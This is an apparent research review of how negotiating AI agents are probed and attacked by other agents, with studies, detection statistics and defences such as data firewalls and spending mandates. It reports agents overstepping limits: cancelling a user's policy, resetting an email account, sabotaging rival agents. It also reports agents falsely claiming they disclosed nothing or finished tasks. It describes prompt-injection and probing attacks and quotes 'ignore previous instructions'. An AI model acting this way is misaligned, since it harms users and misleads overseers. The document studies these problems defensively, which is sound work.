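The four models that Gomaa and colleagues tested on all three kinds of task resisted security attacks better than privacy attacks. On average, security attacks succeeded in 33% of cases and privacy attacks in 64%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap, at 11% and 73%. One likely reason for the gap between the two kinds of attack is that cancelling a policy is a separate step that an agent can stop to question, whereas it can reveal a private fact in the course of a helpful answer.

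GPT-5 resisted least. Attempts to sell the user something unnecessary succeeded in 48 to 66% of cases, depending on the task. Attempts to get the assistant to cancel something succeeded in 58 to 82% of cases, and attempts to misuse the user's email succeeded in at least 68%.

In one insurance case, the user asked the assistant to assess a sports policy and suggest improvements. The provider's agent said the cover was redundant, and the assistant cancelled it without checking whether the new policy covered climbing and diving. The user had given the assistant the power to cancel policies, so no technical barrier stopped it. Its permissions limited which tools it could use, but not what it could use them for.

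### What errors and partial refusals give away

A counterpart can also learn what an agent can do from how it declines a request. Suppose a supplier's agent asks a company's agent for a rival's contract. "I can't find that file" reveals little, but "you don't have permission to see that file" confirms that the file exists. If the company's agent replies, "I can't send the contract, but I can summarise it", it can evidently open the file, and its limit seems to cover the document but not its contents.

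An agent that passes on an error message can reveal more than a spending cap. A counterpart that reads "Payment needs a manager's approval" learns that someone else has to finish the payment, and a more detailed message may even name the manager. The counterpart then knows what to ask for next and whom to approach.

Such answers may contain none of the protected text, so a filter between the agents that searches only for that text would let them through. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts confirmations, denials and selective edits as possible disclosures.

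An agent can give a secret away by acting on it, even if it says nothing. In one test from *AgentTell* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, Claude opened a guide for premium subscribers. The website's log recorded the visit, which revealed the user's subscription. Claude still told the user that it hadn't shared the plan's name with the site. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked, agents explicitly but falsely said they had disclosed no personal details. People therefore can't rely on their agent's account to find out what a counterpart learned.

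### Harmless requests that add up

Some requests are acceptable individually but not in combination. Suppose a shop's agent is arranging a rice delivery with a wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler's agent asks how many bags the shop sells a day, and the shop's agent says 40. Later it asks how many bags are left, and is told 120. It also asks how soon another supplier could deliver, and is told five days.

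Each question is reasonable when two businesses are planning a delivery. Together, the answers show that the shop will run out of rice in three days and can't get more from the other supplier for five. The wholesaler now knows that the shop's alternative is poor, so it can raise its price.

Requests for action can combine in the same way. An agent might be allowed to share a document with a supplier's staff and to add people to the staff list. Someone who gets it to add an outsider to the list and share the document can give that outsider access.

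Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, note that a long conversation lets someone split a harmful request into parts that seem harmless. An agent that judges each message separately will miss the pattern. It needs a record of what it has revealed across all sessions and counterparts, because the three questions about rice could come from three different agents.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

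The tests so far used simulated users or tasks. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how outsiders interacted with six agents that had working email accounts, stored files and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers dealt with them over two weeks in February 2026, and many tried to make them fail.

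The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions. In at least one case, an outsider gained partial control of the system. Some agents also reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

In one case, persistence led an agent to take a drastic step. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret. It did, but it revealed that there was a secret. She then pressed it to delete the email concerned. It had no tool to do this and suggested other options, but she kept pushing. It sought confirmation from her rather than its owner, then reset its email account and lost access to its mail. It didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

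The agents didn't always give in. They referred some suspicious emails to their owners, and Shapira and colleagues also report several failed attempts. In their timeline of the experiment, the researchers label eight cases as harmful and four as defensive.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often agents fail, so these counts aren't success rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. The outsiders were mostly people, and people also prompted most of what the agents did. The experiment shows what a determined person could get from these agents, but not whether another agent could do the same.

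### When agents ask one another

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests in which most of the pressure came from other agents. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had spent weeks posting in forums, exchanging messages and trading goods on an internal platform. They ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family.

In one test, a single malicious message spread from agent to agent and got all six agents in the group to disclose private data. It circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, at the expense of the agents' principals. In a later article, Huang and colleagues write that such messages passed through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives six. The test was closer to prompt injection than to probing, because the agents treated a stranger's message as an instruction.

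In another test, which was more like probing, the attacker never contacted the target directly but used another agent as a go-between. Over five messages, the target's agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. This is a problem for contextual integrity because an agent can judge only the recipient it sees. The go-between might have been a suitable recipient for some of those facts, even though the attacker was not.

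Microsoft Research also saw some agents become more cautious. One agent's post about privacy became one of the most popular on the platform, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research didn't report how many attacks this stopped.

Agents can also pick up carelessness from one another. Priyanshu and colleagues simulated a social network of 2,533 agents for 25 days. Replies leaked private information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked some, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't. Imitation may not explain the whole difference, because some forums, such as those for introductions, invite everyone to share personal details.

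Telling agents to protect private information reduced leaks much more for some models than for others. In a separate test, Priyanshu and colleagues placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the network, usually with added posts that made sharing seem normal. The instruction cut the number of posts and replies with leaks from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

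## How can an agent detect probing without accusing honest counterparts?

Naming a low price to see how the other side reacts is ordinary bargaining, so an agent's principal has to decide what counts as misconduct before the agent can look for it.

### Where bargaining becomes misconduct

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids US lawyers negotiating for clients to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* quotes a comment on the rule, according to which "generally accepted conventions in negotiation" mean that some statements, such as estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

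The ABA's *Formal Opinion 06-439* (2006) allows lawyers to bluff about how far a client will go, as a form of "posturing" or "puffing". But a lawyer can't misstate what something costs. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives the example of a false figure for something that will cost only $20 per employee. Under Kansas Courts' version of *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts, but failing to act can sometimes amount to misrepresentation.

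By this standard, a buyer's agent that can pay $2.00 for a bag of rice may offer $1.20 and even claim that $1.30 is its limit. If it invents a shop that sells the same rice for $1.10, it has probably violated the standard.

The rule has two weaknesses as a guide for agents. It covers only false statements, and most probing contains none. It also relies on conventions that both sides understand. Human negotiators know that a "final offer" may not be final, but that convention doesn't protect an agent that takes the phrase literally.

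Financial regulators go further and treat some truthful probing as suspect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists two such practices among its indicators of market manipulation, and both definitions depend on the trader's purpose. One is the use of small "ping orders" in dark pools. The other is "phishing", in which a trader uses orders to uncover other people's orders and then trades on what it learns.

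Online auctions have a similar problem. On eBay, a bidder can enter a secret maximum and let the site bid automatically up to it. *eBay's proxy bidding* (Engelberg and Williams, 2009) describes a strategy that lets a seller discover the highest bidder's maximum and take that bidder's whole surplus. It estimates that sellers or their accomplices placed 1.39% of all eBay bids this way. This misconduct is easier to identify because the seller is pretending to be a customer.

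Companies whose agents deal with one another could agree on such lines in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists practices they might cover, including misreporting one's needs, building trust to betray it when the stakes are highest, and finding a flaw in the other side's agent and designing a strategy around it. It also notes that a principal may promise fair dealing while its agent works out a different strategy during the negotiation. Evidence against an agent is therefore not always evidence against its principal.

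Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms for help with these questions. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. It was also considering how often an agent should consult its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea was for the user to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that Anthropic was studying norms for negotiations between models and declined to comment.

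Principals may lose little when their agents bargain considerately. Colliander notes that in Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to help everyone get a book they liked. But that was a friendly exchange among colleagues, where nobody had much to gain from ruthlessness.

### Signals an agent can use

An agent can watch for behaviour that is more common among probers, but it can't observe a counterpart's purpose. Each such behaviour also has an innocent explanation.

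| Signal | Why it suggests probing | Why an honest counterpart might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the task doesn't need | The answers are useful only for finding a limit | Curiosity, or a need it hasn't explained |
| Repeated offers that are nearly identical | Small changes can locate a price limit | Ordinary haggling |
| Withdrawal after the agent accepts | The counterpart wanted the answer, not the goods | Its principal refused approval or found a better price |
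| Restarted conversations | A new session hides earlier questions | A lost connection, or an agent without memory |

Withdrawals deserve particular attention, because a non-binding question about price is useful to a prober only if it can then seek a better price. But a principal who reviews every purchase will also sometimes reject a deal their agent has agreed to. An agent that treated every withdrawal as bad faith would penalise people for supervising their agents.

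Timing and wording can also help an agent detect probing. In the CONVERSE simulations by Gomaa and colleagues, improper requests often came in the second or third turn, after the two sides had made progress on the real task. A polite and productive start is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The requests also often used official-sounding phrases such as "standard protocol", though many honest companies use them too.

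### Adding up weak evidence

An agent can combine weak signals with a sequential test, which updates a running total of the evidence after each turn and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s to inspect manufactured goods without testing more of them than necessary.

Suppose 1 counterpart in 100 is a prober. Off-task questions fill 40% of a prober's turns and 10% of an honest counterpart's. An off-task question is then four times as likely to come from a prober, while any other turn is only two-thirds as likely (60% against 90%). If *k* of the first *n* turns contain off-task questions, Bayes' rule gives:

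odds of probing = (1/99) × 4^k × (2/3)^(n − k)

The part after 1/99 is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the conversation favours probing over honesty.

| Off-task questions | Turns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 8.4 | 8% |
| 5 | 8 | 303 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 135 | 58% |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 15% |

Five off-task questions in eight turns are strong evidence of probing, but a prober can spread the questions across five identities, each of which asks one in two turns. The agent then puts the probability of probing at 2.6% in each conversation. If the agent knew that all five conversations came from one source, it would count five off-task questions in ten turns and put the probability at 58%. The test therefore depends on linking a counterpart's sessions, which is one reason for identity and reputation systems.

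A prober can also lower suspicion in advance by behaving normally. Ten ordinary turns followed by five off-task questions give a probability of probing of only 15%, because the ordinary turns offset much of the evidence from the questions. A change-detection test prevents this by never letting the likelihood ratio fall below 1, so the last five questions alone raise it to 1,024. However, it produces more false alarms, because an honest counterpart's ordinary turns don't count in its favour either.

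The result is also sensitive to the assumed rates. If honest counterparts ask off-task questions in 20% of their turns, such questions in five of eight turns imply a 12% chance of probing instead of 75%. A chatty customer may also ask several in a row, and the formula would count each one as independent evidence.

An agent can limit false alarms by choosing a high threshold. If it raises the alarm only when the likelihood ratio reaches 100, at most 1% of honest counterparts will ever trigger it, however long they talk. This guarantee, known as Ville's inequality, holds even if the turns aren't independent. But an honest counterpart's chance of asking an off-task question must never exceed 10%, whatever it asked before, and the chatty customer may not meet that condition.

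*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a test of this type and calculates that the number of harmful events an adversary can cause above the normal rate before the alarm grows roughly with the square root of the length of the deployment. Over four times as many episodes, a careful adversary could cause about twice as many extra events. Applied to probing, this means that a patient counterpart can always learn something, but more and more slowly. The test cannot detect a prober that never exceeds the honest rate.

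Even an incautious prober may finish before the alarm goes off. At the rates above, it takes about 15 turns or more on average for the probability that the counterpart is probing to reach 50%. A binary search for a price limit can finish in seven turns, and because its questions are about price, a test that counts only off-task questions would miss it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector is quite accurate, most of the counterparts it flags may be honest. Suppose it catches 90% of probers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 100 of 10,000 counterparts are probers, it flags 90 of them and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of the 585 it flags are probing.

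The same detector's alarms are more reliable where probing is more common. If 1 counterpart in 10 probes, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If only 1 in 100 does, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many commercial agents probe, so an agent's developer can't yet tell which case applies.

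Published accuracy figures can obscure the problem because researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary messages. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) describes a monitoring agent that reads the messages agents send one another. A November 2026 revision reports a test on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 benign messages. Using Google's Gemma 4 12B, the monitoring agent wrongly flagged 11% of the benign messages and had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

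Those two figures imply that the detector caught about 84% of the attacks and that about 88% of its alarms were right. If only 1 message in 100 were an attack, about 7% of its alarms would be right.

Thresholds can also fail when a detector moves to a new setting. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that adds up risk over a conversation. With a threshold taken from one dataset, it flagged all 120 ordinary chatbot conversations in a sample. After recalibration on another dataset, it flagged none in a sample of about 1,000. A second detector, recalibrated in the same way, flagged 12% or 20%, depending on which version of the dataset supplied the threshold. A shop therefore needs to test a detector on conversations with its own honest customers before using it.

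### From suspicious queries to suspicious conversations

Companies that offer machine-learning models online faced this problem before agents began to negotiate. A customer who sends enough queries can use the answers to build a copy of the model, or to search for a tiny change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Each query may look harmless on its own, so researchers began to examine the whole sequence of queries.

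PRADA, a detector published by Mika Juuti and colleagues in 2019, measured how far each new query lay from the customer's earlier ones. These distances tended to follow a bell curve for ordinary customers, but not for the artificial queries used to copy a model. In the same year, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing each customer's queries and looking for many that were nearly alike, because someone searching for a small change to an image submits many slightly different versions of it. Blacklight, published by Huiying Li and colleagues in 2022, compared compact fingerprints of queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts no longer hid the similar queries.

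Attackers have since adapted by making their queries less alike, or by adjusting them until the detector no longer flags them. This usually takes extra queries, so the defence still has some value, but it may not stop a determined attacker.

This approach is harder to use in bargaining because haggling consists largely of similar offers, whereas an honest user seldom sends an image service fifty versions of one picture. Gosmar and Dahl had this problem when they tested a behavioural check on conversations of several turns. The check found patterns that fixed rules had missed, but it could not distinguish legitimate repetition from probing.

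Checking the whole conversation helps detect some attacks. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) compares detectors that use one turn at a time with detectors that use more of the conversation. The single-turn detectors reached an F1 of at most 0.26, even when they used a capable language model, and prevented only 15% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A detector that used three consecutive turns did better, and one that used features of the whole interaction did best. The best detector ran in under 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough to check every turn.

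A detector may also need to know what ordinary work looks like. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) introduces DART, which tracks changes in an agent's internal activity as messages arrive and adds up those that point towards risk. At first, much of the total came from ordinary tool use, such as the difference between a tool's reply and a user's message. In one comparison, an attack scored higher than a harmless conversation 75% of the time. Removing one more ordinary pattern from the measurements raised this to 91%. DART requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its model may not have.

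Another approach is to question the suspected agent. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bot-Mod, a moderator for social networks used by AI agents. Bot-Mod considers five possible intentions behind a post, including honest contribution and "elicitation", which means getting others to reveal information or take actions while sounding routine. It first estimates the probability of each intention from the post, then asks the agent up to three set questions.

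After each answer, a language model calculates how likely an agent with each of the five intentions would be to use those words, and Bot-Mod updates the probabilities. A smooth answer clears an agent only if it fits an honest intention better than the others. On a combined measure of its results, Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on familiar kinds of case and 0.684 on unfamiliar ones, 22% and 14% better than the best alternative. It still made many mistakes, and it assigns any intention not on its list to the closest one that is.

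A social network can require its members to answer a moderator's questions, but a shop's agent can't require a customer's agent to answer. An honest agent may refuse because the questions themselves look like probing, and a dishonest one may learn from them what the shop worries about.

### What an alarm justifies

The right response depends on the probability of probing and on how much would be lost if the counterpart is honest. Suppose a seller loses 10 by walking away from an honest buyer and saves 20 by walking away from a prober. It should walk away only if the probability of probing is above one in three, so an alarm that is right 15% of the time doesn't justify it. Declining to answer one unnecessary question might cost the seller 0.50 with an honest buyer and save 10 with a prober, which makes it worthwhile at any probability above about 5%.

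Weak evidence therefore justifies mild, reversible steps. The agent can ask why the counterpart needs the information, decline to answer but continue with the sale, or refer a decision to its principal. Ending the deal requires stronger evidence, and reporting the counterpart to other sellers requires stronger evidence still. If thousands of shops used the same detector, they could all refuse to deal with an honest customer who asks questions in an unusual way.

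DART follows this principle. Its operator chooses how many harmless conversations may trigger an alarm, which sets the threshold. When an alarm sounds, DART identifies the message that contributed most, adds a reminder about it and has the agent reconsider its next action. A false alarm may therefore delay an honest counterpart a little, but it doesn't end the deal.

A late alarm also does harm. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a detector for attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, defines the ideal stopping point as the last turn at which it is still acceptable to stop. Stopping earlier is needlessly cautious, and stopping later is unsafe. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures delay as the average fraction of a conversation that passes before a correct alarm. That average excludes missed attacks, so a detector that catches only the most obvious ones can appear fast. In a negotiation,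 the number of questions the agent has already answered matters more than the fraction of the conversation that has passed, because the agent can't take its answers back.

A warning is useful only if the agent knows how to act on it. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) simulated used-car sales in which the seller's agent knew about a hidden defect. A third agent compared the seller's written reasoning with its messages and warned the buyer when it noticed concealment. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but less capable buyers often failed to turn a warning into a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals. Real sellers are also unlikely to let a buyer's monitor read their agents' reasoning, so a monitor in ordinary trade would have much less evidence.

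### The cost of too much suspicion

Two of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments illustrate why developers can't solve the problem just by making agents more distrustful. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. Four scripted "scouts" each reported part of what was happening, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

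Newer models were better at judging whom to believe. As the unreliable scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

In the second experiment, agents did better if they trusted one another. Groups of four chose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option in about 85% of cases, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the models could understand the evidence once they had it.

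An agent that became more sceptical of everyone might do better with the lying scout, but it would be more likely to dismiss a lone colleague who was right. Distrust doesn't explain all the low scores in the second experiment, however. Some agents may never have shared what they knew, or may have dropped it once the others agreed. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that a better model can improve at one task without getting worse at the other. The lying scout could be caught because its reports could be compared with other reports. A shopping agent can similarly check a claimed rival price against the rival's website.

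Agents can also see hostility where there is none. In a third experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work.

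All three agents were only following instructions that happened to conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. In many runs that ended well, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

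## How can designers make each probe reveal less?

A seller's agent that truthfully answers every question about price reveals its floor in about seven questions. The strongest protections against this don't depend on the model's judgement, because a counterpart can influence it.

### Keep the secret from the agent that talks

An agent can't reveal a figure it has never seen. A seller whose true floor is 37 can tell its agent that the floor is 45. A counterpart may trick the agent into revealing 45, or find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, but it can't learn 37 from the agent. The seller loses the buyers who would have paid between 37 and 45, unless the agent passes their offers on to the seller.

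A weaker version keeps the floor in a separate program that reports only whether a given price is acceptable. The agent then has no number to repeat if someone asks for its lowest price. But the counterpart can still run the binary search by getting the agent to check one price after another. Cryptographic methods that compare two limits without revealing either could prevent this, but both sides would have to use them.

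Personal facts are harder to withhold, because an agent needs some information about a traveller to book a trip. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) place a second language model between the user's files and the assistant. This "data abstraction firewall" rewrites the data the assistant requests in less specific terms before the assistant receives it. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult".

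The data abstraction firewall receives only the raw data and a set of rules, not the counterpart's messages or even the assistant's query. A filter placed on the assistant's outgoing messages instead would have to read a conversation that the counterpart had helped to write, so the counterpart could try to manipulate the filter as well as the assistant.

Deleting private files would be safer still, but Gomaa and colleagues point out that necessary and private facts are often in the same document. The email about the couple's new home, for example, mentions both the number of bedrooms they want and their fertility appointment. An assistant also needs some private data to infer what its user wants, even if it should never share that data.

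On the travel tasks in the CONVERSE benchmark, this firewall alone cut successful privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 88.5% to 29.3%, and the assistant completed slightly more of the required plan. But these results are weak evidence about bargaining, because the travel rules let budget preferences through as ranges. That is reasonable when a hotel has fixed prices, but a seller who can haggle wants to know the top of the range.

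### Put spending limits outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce a limit that the model might lose track of or reason its way around. One method uses a signed mandate, a digital document in which the principal states what the agent may buy and the most it can spend. The principal's device signs the document cryptographically, so any later change invalidates the signature. Before money moves, the payment software checks the signature and compares the charge with the spending cap.

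Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses such mandates. A user can sign the exact basket at purchase or, if the agent will shop alone, sign its instructions and price limit beforehand.

With such a check, the agent that had $500 and agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone could still have sent its acceptance, but the payment would have failed. A seller can protect itself in the same way with a line of code that blocks any sale below cost.

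A mandate caps the loss, but a shop can still find the cap by trying to charge $140, then $130, then $120 until a payment goes through. If the shop receives the mandate itself, it can read the cap there. A designer can make this harder by having the payment company check the cap privately, return the same "declined" message for every kind of failure, and suspend the mandate after two failed charges.

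The cap also doesn't prevent bad deals below it. If the buyer in the rice example sets a cap of $2.00, a seller can still talk the agent into paying $1.99, which leaves the buyer one cent of the dollar at stake. It therefore helps to put the true limit in the payment software and a stricter one in the agent's instructions.

### Make refusals uninformative

Refusing to answer a question can itself reveal the secret. Suppose a company lets people ask for the highest salary in any group of its staff, as long as the answer doesn't reveal what a particular person earns. Someone asks about a team of four and learns that the highest salary is $90,000. They then ask about the same team without Ann. If the highest salary among the other three is lower, answering would reveal that Ann earns $90,000, so the company refuses. But anyone who knows the company's rule can infer her salary from the refusal.

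If somebody else on the team also earns $90,000, the answer is still $90,000 and the company can give it. If only Ann earns that much, the answer would be lower and would expose her salary, so the company refuses. Because it refuses only in that case, the asker can infer Ann's salary from the refusal.

In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a solution they called *simulatable auditing*. The system must decide whether to refuse a question by looking only at that question and the earlier questions and answers, never at the secret. The asker could work out, or "simulate", the decision in advance, so the asker learns nothing from a refusal. In the salary example, the company would refuse the second question whatever Ann earned.

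A seller's agent can apply the same test to questions about price. Suppose the counterpart knows only that the floor is between 0 and 100, and the agent answers a question only if both a yes and a no would leave a range at least 20 wide. With a floor of 37, the agent says it would accept 50 but not 25, so the counterpart learns that the floor is between 25 and 50. The agent then refuses to say whether it would accept 37.50, because either answer would leave a range only 12.50 wide. It would refuse for any floor between 25 and 50, so the refusal reveals nothing more about the floor.

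If the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the buyer's best offer is now 50, and the seller gains 13. After the full seven-question search, the buyer would have offered 37.50 and the seller would have gained only 0.50.

This protection also makes the agent refuse some harmless questions. If the counterpart asks about 30 instead of 37.50, the true answer is no, which would leave a range of exactly 20. The agent must still refuse, because a yes would have left a range of only 5.

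The method has two other weaknesses in bargaining. It assumes that the agent knows everything the counterpart has already learned, including in other sessions and under other names. It also works only for non-binding questions. An agent can decline to discuss a price of 40, but ignoring a binding offer of 40 in effect turns it down.

The same test is useful for personal facts. An agent that says "no medical needs" for healthy travellers and "I can't discuss that" for everyone else reveals who has a medical condition. It should give the same answer for both groups.

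### Add randomness and keep it

A designer can also make answers partly random. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, measures how much protection this gives. They wanted to publish statistics without revealing whether any one person was in the data, but the definition also works for a single hidden limit. An agent's way of replying is ε-differentially private if, for any two limits A and B that it might have and any reply it might give:

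P(reply if the limit is A) ≤ e^ε × P(reply if the limit is B)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the designer chooses. By Bayes' rule, a single reply can change the counterpart's odds between two possible limits by a factor of at most e^ε. If an agent answers yes-or-no questions truthfully 80% of the time, each reply can change the odds by a factor of 4, so ε is about 1.39. With an ε of 0.1, the factor is only 1.11, but the agent has to answer falsely 47.5% of the time.

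The guarantee weakens with each answer, because the values of ε add up. Ten replies with an ε of 0.1 can multiply the odds by 2.7, and 50 replies can multiply them by 148. These are worst cases, since some replies will partly cancel each other out. But a designer who wants a fixed level of protection must eventually stop the agent from answering.

Strict differential privacy also conflicts with a firm limit. An agent with a firm floor of 50 never accepts 40. If the same agent would sometimes accept 40 with a floor of 30, no finite ε satisfies the formula, because an acceptance rules out a floor of 50. A designer can use a looser definition that allows a small chance of failure, or add noise only to what the agent says, not to what it accepts.

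A simpler approach is to add a random markup to the floor, such as anything from 0 to 20 on a floor of 37. This doesn't meet the strict definition either, but it never causes a sale at a loss. How well it hides the floor depends on how often the agent draws a new markup.

If the agent draws a new random markup for every answer, a counterpart can remove the protection by asking repeatedly. If it asks for the best price 19 times, the lowest answer will be, on average, only 1 above the floor. It can also estimate the floor by averaging the answers and subtracting the average markup of 10.

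If the agent draws the markup once and keeps it, asking again doesn't help the counterpart. With a markup of 12, the agent behaves as if its floor were 49. The counterpart can find the 49, but it learns only that the true floor is between 29 and 49. Google used this kind of lasting noise in RAPPOR, a 2014 system for collecting statistics from Chrome browsers, so that averaging repeated reports from one user would not reveal the true value.

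The markup has to stay the same across sessions and customers. If each customer gets a separate one, a buyer can send 19 copies of its agent and compare their results. Changes in the floor can also give information away. If the seller's costs fall by 3 and the markup stays the same, the agent's lowest price also falls by 3, so the buyer learns the size of the change. If the agent draws a new markup instead, the buyer gets another sample.

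The markup also loses some deals. Suppose buyers' limits are evenly distributed between 0 and 100, and a sale goes through whenever the buyer's limit is above the lowest price the agent will take. With a floor of 37, 63% of buyers can make a deal. With the random markup, an average of 53% can, so the seller loses about one deal in six. Those deals are the least valuable, because the buyers would have paid little more than 37, and together they account for only about 3% of the possible gain from trade.

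### Remember, ration and refer

Several of these protections depend on the agent remembering what it has said. With a record of past answers, the agent can give the same reply when a counterpart repeats a question, so the repeat reveals nothing new. The tests for detecting probing also use this record.

Limiting the number of questions also helps, but only if the agent can recognise the counterpart. If each customer may ask three yes-or-no questions about price, one customer can narrow a range of 100 to 12.50, but nine copies of that customer that share their answers can narrow it to 0.10 in three rounds. Limiting the total number of questions about each item would prevent this, but a single prober could then use up the questions that honest customers wanted to ask.

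An agent can also refer a decision to its principal, who may notice things that the agent missed. But the choice of what to refer can leak information, just as a refusal can. If a seller's agent refers only offers between 37 and 45, the counterpart learns that any offer the agent refers is in that range. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet avoids this problem because the user approves every purchase, whatever the price. That takes more of the user's time, and someone who approves dozens of purchases a day may stop checking them.

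Referral to another AI is cheaper, but the supervisor may have the same weakness as the agent. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees persuaded a version of Claude that ran an office shop to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. After Anthropic added a supervising AI, discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them.

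### Filter what the counterpart can say

Abdelnabi and colleagues' second firewall converts the counterpart's free-text messages into a form with fixed fields, such as room type, star rating and price per night. The assistant sees only the form.

The conversion has three stages. A language model first reads the message and fills in the form. An ordinary program then removes any field that isn't on the approved list and any value of the wrong type, such as words in a price field. Finally, the program replaces names with labels. For example, a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3", and the program restores the real name in the assistant's reply. Even if a counterpart manipulates the language model, the model's output still has to pass the program's checks.

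Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the list of fields for each kind of task from conversations with honest providers. Abdelnabi and colleagues left attack conversations out of this step because they might have added fields that no honest provider needs, such as a full medical history. For the data abstraction rules, the model read both honest and hostile conversations because those rules must separate what a task requires from what an attacker might ask for.

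The table shows how GPT-5 did on CONVERSE's travel tasks with each firewall. The last column is the share of the required plan that the model completed during the privacy attacks.

| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Message conversion only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
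| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

Message conversion alone prevented nearly all the security attacks. It also stopped most of the privacy attacks, even though the assistant still had the user's raw data, so much of the leakage must have depended on how the provider's agent asked. The small difference in security between conversion alone and both firewalls together could be due to chance.

The other three models tested also did better with both firewalls. On the travel tasks, privacy attacks succeeded in 7 to 9% of cases for all four models, down from 28 to 89% without protection. Results varied more between models on the full set of travel, property and insurance tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 72.9% to 16.8%.

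Abdelnabi and colleagues say their design leaves no channel for manipulation, which is true of flattery, threats and hidden instructions because the form has no field for them. But the program checks only the format of a value, not whether it is true, so a correctly formatted false price or invented cancellation policy would pass.

The filter would also let through probing by price. Offers of 145, 140 and 135 euros a night are all valid entries in the price field, and the assistant's answers to them reveal as much as they would in an ordinary conversation. The filter therefore protects an agent's facts and permissions much better than its reservation price. It may also discard useful information. If a hotel mentions that its pool is closed that week and the form has no field for this, the traveller won't find out.

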